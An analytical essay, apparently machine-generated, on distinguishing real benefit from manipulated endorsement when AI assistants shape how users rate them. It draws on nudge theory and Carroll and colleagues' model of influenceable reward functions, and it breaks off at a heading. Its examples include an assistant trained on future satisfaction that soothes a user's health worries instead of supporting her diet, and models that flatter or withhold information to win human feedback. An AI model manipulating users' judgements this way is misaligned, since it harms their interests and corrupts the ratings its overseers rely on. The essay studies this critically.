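# Telling real benefit from manipulated endorsement when AI assistants shape how users judge them

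## Why a rise in user approval has two explanations

Companies that sell AI assistants ask users how they feel about them, and usually take a higher score to mean that the product helps more. Suppose one company releases a new version of its writing assistant with two changes. Its engineers have reworked how the assistant suggests edits, and the assistant now shows a message after each task about how much it helped, such as that it saved 25 minutes on a report. Some months after the release, users' average answer to "I am glad I use this as I do" has risen from 5.0 to 6.2 on a seven-point scale. The assistant may now do more for its users, but it may also have changed how they judge what it does, and the company would see the same 6.2 either way.

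The company in the example is imaginary, but real products already give users accounts of their own use. Grammarly, a writing assistant, sends people a weekly report on how much they wrote, how many mistakes they corrected with it and how varied their vocabulary was, with comparisons to other users. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic began testing a similar feature for its assistant, Claude. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a dashboard where people can review up to a year of chats and decide whether the time they spent fits their goals. Claude generates the summary from the chat history, and the help page, Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, says it will show users their patterns "without judgment". Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) noted the oddity of Claude helping users decide when not to use Claude. The dashboard doesn't quantify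 how much Claude helped, so it is milder than the messages in the example, but users are still judging Claude partly from material that Claude supplied.

### What a rating depends on

The 6.2 figure measures endorsement, which here means a user's reported, considered approval of their own use of an assistant. Benefit is how much better or worse things go for the user because of the assistant, whatever the user reports.

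Endorsement is worth measuring because outsiders often do not know what a user wants. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document that sets out how Claude should behave, treats reliance on the assistant as acceptable when it is the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for code and does not want to learn how to write it. An observer who looked only at that person's programming skills might conclude that the reliance was harmful. The person's approval can correct this mistake, but only if the assistant's influence did not produce that approval.

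Users do not read the benefit off directly. They form a belief about it, and then they apply a standard of judgement: what they count as good help, how much each part of it matters, and what each point on the rating scale means to them. The economist Goff (2022), in *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*, writes a survey answer as R = r(H), where H is the person's underlying state and r is a "reporting function", the person's own rule for turning that state into one of the available categories. An assistant needs one more step, since people can be wrong about how much a tool helped them. The rating becomes

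R = s(b(B)),

where B is the benefit, b turns it into a belief about the benefit, and s is the standard that turns the belief into a number. A change in any of the three can raise R.

Suppose a user's rating rises from 5 to 6, and we measure benefit by time saved. The old version saved her 20 minutes a week, and she knew this and thought it deserved a 5. Perhaps the new version saves her 35 minutes, and she notices and gives it a 6 by the same standard. Perhaps it still saves 20, but the messages have persuaded her that it saves 35. Or perhaps she knows it still saves 20, but she now cares more about speed and less about sounding like herself, so she gives the same saving a 6.

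People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In the experiments in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected simple tasks to take 43.3 seconds with AI help, but the tasks took 86.2. A message from the assistant could widen such an error without containing a false statement, because someone has to decide how to count time saved. Microsoft reports "Copilot Assisted Hours" to managers at firms that use its Copilot assistant, and this metric counts a summary of an hour-long meeting as one hour, whether the employee would otherwise have attended the meeting or skipped it.

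The way an answer appears on screen can also affect how users judge it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for one. The site randomly either showed an answer as the model wrote it or replayed a stored answer in a fraction of a second. Across 265 texts that appeared both ways, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared almost instantly. Voters also called the instant version less complete and more often incorrect.

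Chen and colleagues connect this with the "labor illusion", which Buell and Norton described in 2011. Users of a simulated travel site valued it more when they watched a display of the search in progress, regardless of how many sites it searched. A message about how much an assistant has helped is also a display of work. The voting result needs some care, though, because visitors were choosing between single answers, not assessing their own habits of use. Text that appears gradually may also be easier to read, which would be a small real benefit.

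A rating scale has no fixed unit. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, point out that the steps of a life-satisfaction scale don't correspond to a unit like the metre or the kilogram. Most of the people they surveyed perceived some change over time in what they meant by "0" and "10". Users' standard for good help may change too. Grammarly's report labels the week's word count "productivity", and a user who sees that label every week might come to measure output in words without anyone having argued for it.

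### Four ways to reach 6.2

Approval can rise because the assistant helps users more, because users come to believe it helps more, or because they change the standard they judge it by. The company can treat the last two as a single explanation, a change in judgement, because either can raise the rating without the assistant helping anyone more. If users believe the assistant helps more because they noticed a real improvement, their judgement has not changed in this sense. Benefit and judgement can also change together, and their effects on the rating can be opposite.

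| Case | What happened to users | What the rise from 5.0 to 6.2 reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit rose, judgement did not change | The new suggestions save time and improve the text. Users notice and rate as they always did. | More help |
| Judgement changed, benefit did not | The suggestions are no better than before. The messages changed what users believe about them or what they want from them. | A different way of judging the same help |
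| Both rose | The suggestions are better, and the messages also made users rate any given amount of help more highly. | Some of each, in unknown shares |
| Benefit fell while approval rose | Users spend longer repairing poor suggestions, and the messages more than make up for it in the ratings. | A change of judgement large enough to hide a loss |

The company should keep the new suggestions in the first case and withdraw them in the last, but it can't tell from the averages which case applies. The mismatched cases are also plausible. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports two studies of the same four assistants with different participants, one on discussing policy questions and one on revising emails. Across the two studies, people gave lower satisfaction ratings to the assistant instructed to put accuracy before agreement than to the other three, but the quality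 of the final emails in the second study did not differ significantly between the four.

In the mixed case, users might never have noticed the better suggestions without the messages. If so, the rise depended on both, and it makes little sense to divide the 1.2 points between them.

### When a change of judgement discredits approval

Even if the company learns that the messages changed how its users judge, that alone does not count against their approval. A writing teacher also changes how pupils judge. A pupil may arrive believing that long words make good prose, leave preferring short ones, and think better of the lessons at the end than she did at the start. The teacher changed her standard, yet few people would call her gratitude the result of manipulation.

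An assistant can also show users a benefit they had overlooked. If it has been catching wrong figures in someone's reports, a message listing them will raise its rating without increasing the benefit, and the new rating will be more accurate. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make the general point in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that advice is often meant to change beliefs or actions, so a change in the user is not in itself evidence of harm. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that influence may be the main thing educational assistants offer.

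Manipulated endorsement is therefore endorsement that rose because the assistant improperly changed the user's beliefs or standard of judgement, not because the benefit rose. This is narrower than all endorsement that the assistant affected. The distinction depends almost entirely on what counts as "improper", which is hard to define.

One way to try to tell benefit from manipulation is to appeal to the user's real values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose control of their own judgement in conversations with AI, defines "value judgment distortion" as a change in someone's sense of good and bad that does not reflect their authentic values. The definition covers confident moral verdicts that a user adopts "without critical engagement", which a researcher could look for in a transcript. Authenticity is harder to judge, because a value someone has learned from others can still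 seem to be their own. For example, a pupil who came to prefer short words in a writing class did not have that preference when she enrolled, but it seems to be hers now.

Another approach looks at how much users' preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats shifts in preference as natural and proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may drive them, relative to a baseline with no assistant or a neutral one. In education, the baseline might be a human tutor. For the writing assistant, that suggests a comparison with an honest human editor, who would also have changed some of the users' views over the same months. But speed doesn't reliably distinguish teaching from manipulation, since a good teacher can change a pupil's mind in an afternoon and a little daily flattery would stay under most speed limits. The proposal is most concerned with shifts that leave a person worse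 off, but whether users are worse off is what the company had hoped to learn from the rating.

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to think that no formula based only on a person's preferences before and after a change can distinguish benefit from manipulation. They model an AI system whose actions can change the preferences by which a person evaluates those actions. In one example, the system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. By his original preferences, the first exposure is worth minus 100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new preferences each further exposure is worth plus 100. Most readers will think that his later approval should not count. But the same numbers could represent an education if the system instead showed Bob difficult music that he disliked at first and came to love. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of such a case may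 not be enough to determine the right way to evaluate it. Distinguishing teaching from manipulation also requires facts about how the change came about or what it did to the person's life.

### Why more ratings do not settle it

A larger survey cannot supply those facts. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standard error of the average is 1.2/√n, or 0.12 with 100 users and 0.012 with 10,000. Surveying more users would give the company a much more precise estimate of the 6.2 average but would not help explain it, since every additional user has read the same messages.

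Giving the new version to a random half of users could show that it raises ratings, but not whether it does so through its suggestions or by changing the standard users apply. In Goff's lottery example, chance spreads strict and lenient raters evenly between winners and losers, so comparing the two groups' life satisfaction is informative as long as winning does not itself change how people use the scale. Goff considers this a strong assumption for schooling, which may alter what a person means by an "eight" out of ten. The assumption is at least as doubtful for an assistant that comments on its own usefulness.

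Asking the same users again has a similar defect, because they will answer 6.2 again whether the benefit has lasted or the change in their judgement has. Prati and Senik describe this problem in decades of surveys in which average life satisfaction stayed flat while incomes grew. People may have become harder to satisfy, or they may have become more satisfied and stricter in their grading, and the two are "observationally equivalent" in the ratings. Health researchers use the term "response shift" for a change in a self-rating that comes from a change in the rater's standard. Continued use is no clearer. Li and colleagues note that people who keep choosing something may be showing a preference they already had, the effect of earlier exposure, or both.

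Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to keep to the diet. Alice ends up eating badly, but she feels no guilt and is satisfied. If a researcher asked her every month whether she was satisfied, she would sincerely say yes each time, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first made the request.

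There are four main views on how to interpret such an answer. On the later-verdict view, users' judgement after the influence determines whether they are better off, so Alice's contentment and the 6.2 both count. Supporters of a process test accept endorsement only if it formed legitimately, for example through influence that was open, self-directed and reversible. Under an information test, the 6.2 counts only if it would hold after users learned the relevant facts, including how the assistant influenced them. The agreement test relies least on users' opinions, because it credits the rise only if it agrees with what users do and with measured outcomes, such as the speed and quality of their reports.

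## The view that the user's later verdict decides

If users of the writing assistant now say 6.2, the simplest response is to believe them. The best-developed defence of doing so comes from a debate about government policy. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that governments and firms can steer people's choices without taking any options away, which they called a "nudge". A cafeteria nudges its customers if it puts fruit where they see it first but still sells cake. To tell good nudges from bad ones, Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

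### Why the user's own judgement should count

One reason to accept this criterion is that people know their own lives. A user of the writing assistant knows what her reports are for, what she did with the time she saved, and whether the finished text still sounds like her. The company has to infer these things from usage logs. Her later judgement also has an advantage over her earlier one, because before the release she could only guess what working with the new version would be like.

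A separate reason concerns who is entitled to decide. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, adopts a definition on which an intervention is paternalistic if it aims to correct a person's failure of judgement for that person's own good. The definition is about governments, but a company would be doing much the same if it discounted the 6.2 because its users had come to care about the wrong things. It would also be applying a standard of its own, and neither that standard nor the user's earlier one was free of influence. The user picked hers up from teachers, colleagues and older software. The philosopher Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, notes that most liberals now accept that nobody is the sole author of their own goals. Many of them ask only that people endorse their goals after reflecting on them and on how they formed.

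Defenders of the criterion tend to give both reasons. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, writes that the "lodestar" is people's own judgements, and then that it is welfare, which those judgements are a good but imperfect way to test. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, likewise connect the criterion with both the authority liberals give to individual choosers and choosers' special knowledge of whether they are better off.

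The difference matters when an assistant may have changed how people judge. If a user's verdict counts because it is good evidence of her welfare, an assistant that alters her judgement may have made that evidence less reliable. If it counts because the decision is hers, there is no error to look for. But she has given different verdicts before and after the change, and the principle that she decides does not settle which one to follow.

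In Pettigrew's paraphrase of Thaler and Sunstein, a nudge is legitimate if the person would assent to it afterwards under ideal conditions, so not every favourable survey answer counts. She would have all the time she needed to reflect, all the relevant evidence, unlimited ability to work through it, and no irrational ways of thinking such as a bias towards the status quo. Nobody can run this test, so whoever is nudging has to work out what she would say. She would also have to assent to the nudge itself, not only to the choice it led to. Someone who prefers to make her own mistakes could be glad she chose the salad and still resent the person who steered her towards it.

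Ideal conditions would correct some of what might be wrong with the 6.2. The messages persuaded one user that the assistant saves her 35 minutes a week, when it really saves 20. With all the evidence, she would see her mistake, and her rating would presumably go back from 6 to 5. Another user knows that it saves 20 minutes, but the assistant has led her to care more about speed and less about sounding like herself. She has no false belief to correct, so her rating would stay at 6, and she would still be judging by the standard the assistant gave her.

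If the ideal conditions are supposed to remove her new taste for speed because it is irrational, somebody has to decide which ways of thinking are irrational. Pettigrew gives the example of a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and whom the government would like to nudge up to £200. Whether the worker would assent under ideal conditions depends on whether her strong preference for money now is a bias or just one of her preferences, and theorists of rationality disagree about that. Some critics, including Sugden, doubt that there is an idealised judgement to discover.

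### When the nudge produces the approval

Sunstein sorts nudges by what people wanted beforehand. Often they had a clear aim and the nudge helped them reach it. Luke has heart disease and forgets his pills, so his doctor sends him text messages, and he is glad to get them. Edna, a professor, has long meant to join her university's retirement plan, and she is glad when the university starts to enrol its staff automatically. Other people know they have a problem with self-control. Ted, for example, quits smoking after the government puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets. All three wanted the result in advance, so it is hard to object to their later approval.

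The difficulty arises when people had no settled preference, or when the nudge changed the one they had. Mary prefers her default health plan, which is cheap and covers less than the alternatives. If her default were instead expensive and comprehensive, she would prefer that plan. Thomas is seriously ill and unsure about an operation. He has it if his doctor recommends it and emphasizes what he stands to lose without it, but declines if the doctor advises against it and emphasizes what he stands to lose by having it. Sunstein supposes that Thomas will be content either way, so the doctor cannot use his contentment to decide which advice to give. Paul and Sunstein reach a similar conclusion about life-changing decisions, where people might be happy with whichever option they took.

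It is unclear how often users of AI assistants are in Mary's position. Someone who wants help with commas has a clear aim and can tell whether the assistant met it. Far fewer people will have had a view, before using a writing assistant, about what it should do for a report and what they would give up for that help. For those without one, the assistant's own messages may be the first account of good help they have come across.

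Surveys cannot easily establish even how many people want help with their choices. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had a self-control issue, large or small. Sugden replied that almost anyone could agree to that, and that the question's opening words, "Many people believe", are a standard way of nudging people to agree. He suggested looking instead at whether people take up tools for restraining themselves. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a "panic button" to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week.

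Sugden's main objection is that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of "as judged by themselves". Sometimes they mean what a person would choose with full information, attention and self-control. This meaning covers many nudges, but it lets an expert overrule the actual person. Sugden describes a man, Bill, who has eaten a high-fat diet for years and believes he is eating sensibly. A planner who nudges Bill towards less fat because a better-informed Bill would want it relies on the planner's judgement rather than Bill's. At other times, Thaler and Sunstein mean something people already acknowledge. Thaler once took a bowl of cashew nuts away from his dinner guests, who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. The guests' own judgement counts here, but few nudges are like this.

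Sunstein answers that the criterion is meant to limit what paternalists may do, not to clear nudges of paternalism. He compares a good nudge to a satellite navigation device, which finds a better route than the driver would but leaves the destination to the driver. He also argues that the criterion still rules out some nudges when the nudge itself shapes the preference. In his example, Gretchen likes the high-calorie meals she eats in her employer's cafeteria. The employer moves the salads and fruit to the front, and she now eats those and likes them as well. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the criterion. Sunstein admits that this may not be entirely comforting, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

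Sunstein is right that the criterion excludes some influence, namely influence that leaves people displeased. If the assistant's messages had irritated users, the rating would have fallen and the company would have had a reason to drop the messages. But influence that wins people's approval passes for that very reason. This makes the criterion close to backwards as a way of catching manipulated endorsement, because skilful manipulation is more likely to pass than clumsy manipulation.

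Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, make a related objection using the example of dinner plates. Two researchers had proposed that cafeterias use smaller plates, because large ones create a visual illusion that leads people to take too much food. They had reported that customers were just as satisfied with the small plates. But other researchers argue that the size of a plate shows diners how much it is normal to eat. If so, the small plates may have introduced a bias rather than removed one, and customers' satisfaction would look the same in both cases. Similarly, a message saying that an assistant saved 25 minutes on a report could correct a user's underestimate of its help or teach her what to count as help. Fabian and Dold would give weight only to preferences that people have formed through a longer process of choice and feedback, which shifts the question from whether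 users approve to how they came to approve.

Sugden replies to Sunstein that approval after a nudge may be no more stable than the choice was. Suppose Thomas agrees to the operation and then, shortly before it, reads a medical website that puts the opposite emphasis on the risks. He may now wish he had refused. His judgement about what makes him better off depends on how the facts are presented, so it cannot settle how they should be presented. Similarly, a user might give the writing assistant a 6 just after a message about the minutes it saved and a 5 just after a list of its suggestions that she had to undo.

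This is a good objection to approval that wavers, and some of the 6.2 may be wavering approval. But it has less force against a change that has settled, because a user who has really come to value speed will give the same rating after either message, and again next month.

### Asking before as well as after

Pettigrew discusses cases in which the new values are stable and sincere. In the first, which he calls Happy Parent, someone without children is deciding whether to adopt. She prefers to remain child-free, but she knows from talking to parents that if she adopted, she would bond with the child and her preference would reverse. Suppose the government nudges her into adopting. Afterwards she is very glad that it did, so the nudge passes a test based on her later verdict. But it passes only because it changed her values to favour the goal it steered her towards, which she did not have before.

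An obvious repair is to ask her both before and after the nudge. That would rule out the nudge in Happy Parent, because beforehand she prefers the child-free life. Pettigrew uses a second case, Unhappy Parent, to show that asking at both times is not enough. To make the comparison clear, he puts numbers on how much the person values each life at each time.

| Case | When she judges | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
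|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | Before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| | After not adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Unhappy Parent | Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| | After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| | After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

Before she adopts, the woman in Unhappy Parent values being a parent at 128 and being child-free at 120. Afterwards she values them at 12 and 8. A nudge towards adoption therefore passes by both her earlier and her later preferences. But adopting has made her value both lives much less. She now has a life she values at 12, whereas if she had stayed child-free she would have had one she valued at 120, with a slight regret.

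In Pettigrew's solution, a person's present self makes decisions on behalf of all her selves, past and future, much as the head of a group decides for its members. Each self has its own values, which he calls local utilities. For each possible life, she should multiply the local utility of each self who lives it by the weight she gives that self, then add up the results. This sum is the life's global utility. A nudge is legitimate if her global utilities favour it both before and after the nudge.

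The weights are partly up to her. She owes some weight to each of her selves, unless she finds a self's values morally abhorrent, and she may give less to a future self in whom she does not recognise herself. Suppose that before deciding she gives 3/4 to her present self and 1/4 to her future self. In Happy Parent, the global utility of becoming a parent is

(3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 6 + 32 = 38,

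and the global utility of staying child-free is 12, because her values do not change in that life. In Unhappy Parent, becoming a parent comes to

(3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 96 + 3 = 99,

against 120 for staying child-free. The sum therefore blocks the nudge in Unhappy Parent, as it should. More surprisingly, it allows the nudge in Happy Parent, where the whole discussion started from the thought that the nudge was illegitimate. Pettigrew accepts this result. He now thinks that a government may sometimes nudge people into choices that change their values, though it must first find out what weights they give to their different selves.

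Many people will never have thought about such weights. Pettigrew says the government then needs strong evidence that these people would set the weights in a way that favours the nudge. Otherwise it would be shaping its citizens' goals for them. He suggests that the same worry may apply to any actor with very significant power over someone's life. A company whose assistant comments every day on the work of millions of people might be such an actor.

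### How enthusiastic the later self has to be

What carries the nudge through in Happy Parent is the 128, the value that the new parent puts on her life. It is worth working out how much of that enthusiasm the nudge needed. If x is the later self's value for the parent's life, the nudge passes beforehand when

(3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × x) > 12,

which is true for any x above 24. Nothing in the sum depends on how x got there. A bond with a child counts for exactly as much as a course of flattery that produced the same number.

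She could protect herself by giving her future self less weight, but that only raises the price. With weights of 9/10 and 1/10, x must be above 48, and with 99/100 and 1/100 it must be above 408. In general, if she gives her present self weight w, values the life she is being steered towards at a, and values the alternative at a steady c, the nudge passes when

x > (c − wa) / (1 − w).

If the later self has any weight, a nudge can pass the first half of the test by making that self enthusiastic enough. It should also pass the second half, applied after the nudge, because by then the enthusiastic self is the present one and will usually give itself the most weight.

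The ceiling on a seven-point scale helps a little, because it limits how far a high later rating can offset a low earlier one. Suppose a user would rate her working life without the assistant's messages at 5.0, both now and in the future. She dislikes the idea of software telling her how useful it has been, so she rates a future with the messages at 4.7. After some months of receiving them, she rates it at 6.2. With a weight of 3/4 on the earlier rating and 1/4 on the later one, the sum is 3.525 + 1.55 = 5.075, which is above 5.0, so the messages pass despite her objection. If her earlier rating had been 4.5, the sum would have been 4.925 and they would have failed. If it had been 4, her later rating would have had to be above 8, which the scale does not allow. The ceiling therefore protects users from changes they would have strongly opposed, but not from changes they would have mildly disliked,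 and an assistant's influence on how people judge writing is likely to be the kind they would have mildly disliked.

Pettigrew lets people discount selves whose values they find abhorrent or alien. But the values of a user who has come to overrate her writing assistant are neither, and if the change was slow, she will recognise herself at every stage. Discounting that self because the assistant manipulated it requires an account of manipulation, which Pettigrew's weighting of selves does not provide.

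The addition is also doubtful because it treats the earlier 4.7 and the later 6.2 as amounts of the same thing, which would be false if the standard of judgement had changed. If the messages have made users more generous with their points, part of the 6.2 reflects only a change in how they score. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether one can compare the evaluations of a person's different selves at all. They also point out that the selves could exaggerate. The original Bob might inflate his objection to the conspiracy theories until it outweighs everything his later self will gain. The later Bob could then inflate his approval in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

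### A model in which the user's evaluations change

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model for problems like Bob's. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an AI system's choices, in which the system is in some state s, takes an action a, arrives in a new state s′ and collects a reward R(s, a, s′). The system's goal is to make the total reward as large as possible. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's "cognitive state", which includes beliefs, preferences, moods and whatever else affects how the person evaluates what the system does. Each action can now change both the world and the person, with probabilities

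T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

and each version of the person has a reward function R_θ of its own.

The same event can therefore have several rewards, one for each version of the person, and the system's designer must decide which of them count. Carroll and colleagues argue that treating θ as one more part of the state and writing down a single reward function does not avoid this decision. Either the function evaluates each moment by the standards of the self who exists at that moment, which is already a contestable choice, or it leaves open which self should judge.

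Each time the system shows Bob the theories, the original Bob values that step at −100 and the converted Bob values it at +100. If the system does nothing, the original Bob values the step at +10 and the converted Bob at −100. Suppose there are three steps. If each step is judged by Bob's values at the time, showing him the theories every time is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and doing nothing every time is worth 30. Showing him the theories every time is worth 300 if the final Bob judges all three steps, and −300 if the original Bob does.

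Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Changing the person pays if the new self is easier to please for long enough |
| Final reward | The last self, for the whole period | Any influence is acceptable if the last self approves of it |
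| Initial reward | The first self, for the whole period | Can hold people to values they would have outgrown, or make their later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their values, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, if the person develops just as they would have without the system | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
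| Myopic reward | The present self, for the next step only | Quick influence such as clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer picks as correct | Someone has to pick, and pursuing those values can still push the person away from them |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, each with a veto | Often allows only inaction |

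The final-reward objective comes closest to having users judge an influence after it has affected them, and Carroll and colleagues describe it as "carte blanche" for influence. If each moment is scored as Bob sees it at the time, converting him incurs a loss of 100, and the system needs three steps to make that worthwhile. If the final Bob scores every moment, one step is enough, because he looks back on his own conversion and gives it +100. A survey that asks users how they feel about their use of an assistant some months after a release has the same structure, since any change in them has already happened by the time they answer.

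This matters more if the company also trains the assistant to raise the score. Carroll and colleagues think final reward resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback, where people compare finished answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A model can do well in such comparisons by flattering people or hiding information from them. A company that only measures the 6.2 may still misread it, but it has not selected the assistant for its ability to raise the score.

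The earlier self should not decide instead, because ignoring the later verdict altogether can lead to bad outcomes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it does not make him happy. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he dislikes it at every step once he is a poet. In another example, a man called Charlie approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that followed his starting values would encourage those patterns.

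Carroll and colleagues apply Bob's numbers to a second case, in which an AI personal trainer can either nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa, to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she objects to a nudge as strongly as the original Bob objects to the theories, but once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants it as strongly as the converted Bob wants them. Someone could reasonably think that the trainer should listen to the energetic Diana and that the other system should listen to the original Bob, but no rule based only on the numbers can do both. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a system that starts at random in one of the two situations and will act wrongly in one of them whatever single rule it follows.

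They do not insist on that judgement about Diana, who may have good reason to want a rest. They also consider the reply that the model must have left out relevant facts, and that the cases would no longer match if all of them were included. They answer that collecting all those facts from people would be very hard in practice. The reply seems right in principle, but it does not support the view that the later verdict decides. The missing facts, such as that the theories are false and the exercise is healthy, are not about how strongly anyone approves.

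### Requiring every version of the user to agree

The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal for getting round the choice between selves. They call a policy, meaning a plan for what the system does in each situation, unambiguously desirable if every version of the person likes it at least as much as they would like the system doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ.

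π is the policy, π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and EU_θ is the total reward that version θ of the person would expect, by its own reward function. If several policies qualify, the designer chooses one such that no other qualifying policy does better for one version without doing worse for another. "ParetoUD" refers to the qualifying condition and this selection rule together.

The rule has one clear advantage over the weighted sum, which is that later enthusiasm can never outweigh an earlier objection. However highly the converted Bob values the conspiracy theories, the original Bob can still veto them. But the same veto power often leaves the system with no option except inaction. Inaction always qualifies, because the rule compares every option with it. Any other option needs the agreement of every version of the person that the system could bring about, whether or not it ever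 does. The tired Diana therefore vetoes the exercise, and a pupil who likes long words could veto a writing teacher who would change her taste.

For the writing assistant, correcting a misspelt name would probably pass, because a user wants that done whether she cares most about speed or about sounding like herself. Rewriting her paragraphs in a brisker style would not pass if any version of her would prefer her own sentences. The rule also becomes stricter as assistants become more persuasive, because an assistant that could change its users in more ways has to satisfy more possible versions of them, even if it never tries to change anyone. Carroll and colleagues say that when no action qualifies, the designers may need to ask whether to build the system at all. That is sensible advice about a system that spreads conspiracy theories, but the same standard would also rule out much education.

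Unanimity does not stop every bad change either. In Unhappy Parent, both versions of the woman prefer life as a parent, one by 128 to 120 and the other by 12 to 8, so the rule permits a nudge towards adoption. The rule compares the options within each version of a person but never compares one version with another, so it does not exclude a change that makes every option seem worse to her but keeps them in the same order.

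An assistant could have this effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a user would rate her working life at 5 without the assistant and 5.5 with it. For months its messages list the mistakes it has caught, and she loses confidence in her writing. She now rates her working life at 3 with the assistant and thinks it would be 2 without it. She has endorsed the assistant both before and after the change, but if she had never started using it, she would still rate her working life at 5. This influence fails Pettigrew's sum, since (3/4 × 5.5) + (1/4 × 3) is 4.875, which is below 5. A company could require an influence to pass both the weighted sum and the unanimous vote. That would stop the messages that wear this user down and the ones that win her over against her earlier wishes. However, the pupil could still veto her writing teacher.

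## The view that the way approval was formed decides

The pupil's veto over her writing teacher seems unreasonable because she signed up for the class, her teacher explained what long words do to a sentence, and she could have argued or stopped coming. The unanimity rule ignores these facts. Suppose the teacher had instead asked the other pupils to snigger whenever she read a long word aloud. She might have ended up with the same taste for short words and held it just as firmly, but most people would trust that taste less.

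Supporters of a process test think such cases show that the way an approval was formed can discredit it, regardless of its content or strength. On their view, the company may take the 6.2 at face value if its users reached that judgement legitimately, even if their standard of judgement changed along the way. Otherwise, it should discount the figure, even if every user would give the same answer next year.

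Pettigrew (2026), in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, describes a host who offers a visitor an ornament from her shelf. The host is sincerely altruistic and endorses her altruism when she reflects on it, but she became altruistic because her family punished her whenever she wanted something for herself. Pettigrew thinks the visitor would do wrong to take the ornament, though less wrong than if he had threatened her. Her altruism is genuine, and altruism can be admirable, so the problem must lie in how she acquired it. Other people's influence alone can't be the problem, since it shapes nearly everyone's preferences.

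The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomous people as directed by considerations and desires that are not "simply imposed" on them from outside. A test of how approval was formed has to distinguish outside influences that impose a preference from those that only help someone form one.

### Three people who come to love jazz

In a sequence of posts, *The Value Change Problem*, the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of an institution. She looks at procedure because, once someone's values have changed, it is unclear what standard to use to judge whether the new ones are better.

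Ammann compares three people who don't love jazz at first. Daniel is so bored at a concert that he falls asleep, but his friend adores the music and he suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and he gradually comes to love jazz. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, software that selects videos for each viewer, starts showing him a stream of videos about the joys of jazz, and within a few weeks he is obsessed.

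Since all three end up loving jazz, the difference must lie in how they got there. Ammann looks at how far each person directed the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel chose to start and could have given up in any week. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meetings, but the cult's methods then took away much of her control. Ammann does not class Finley's case as clearly legitimate or clearly illegitimate. Nobody coerced Finley, who could presumably have closed the app, but Finley had no prior interest in jazz, and the recommender served its owner's commercial aims and may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

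Many users of the writing assistant are probably in Finley's position. They chose it for help with their reports, not to learn what good help is, and the messages about how much it helped came with an update.

It is puzzling how anyone can direct a change towards a value they do not yet hold. The beauty of jazz can't have moved Daniel at first, because he couldn't hear it. But if he was only trying to please his friend, it is hard to see why he would end up valuing the music itself. Ammann's answer draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of "proleptic" reasons. These rest on a value that the person only partly grasps, through what Callard calls an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Daniel understood enough to suspect that jazz had some value and to know that he had not yet found it. He could act on that suspicion, so the change was partly his own work.

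The same can happen with a writing assistant. Suppose a user vaguely senses that her reports are bloated and asks the assistant to show her what she could cut and why. After some months, she values concision for its own sake and rates the assistant by that new standard. Her new rating can pass a process test, but it might be rejected under a rule that lets her old preferences override it. Another user may come to equate good help with minutes saved simply because she saw the number in a message every day, without being given a comparable reason to change her standard.

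### What is wrong with hidden influence

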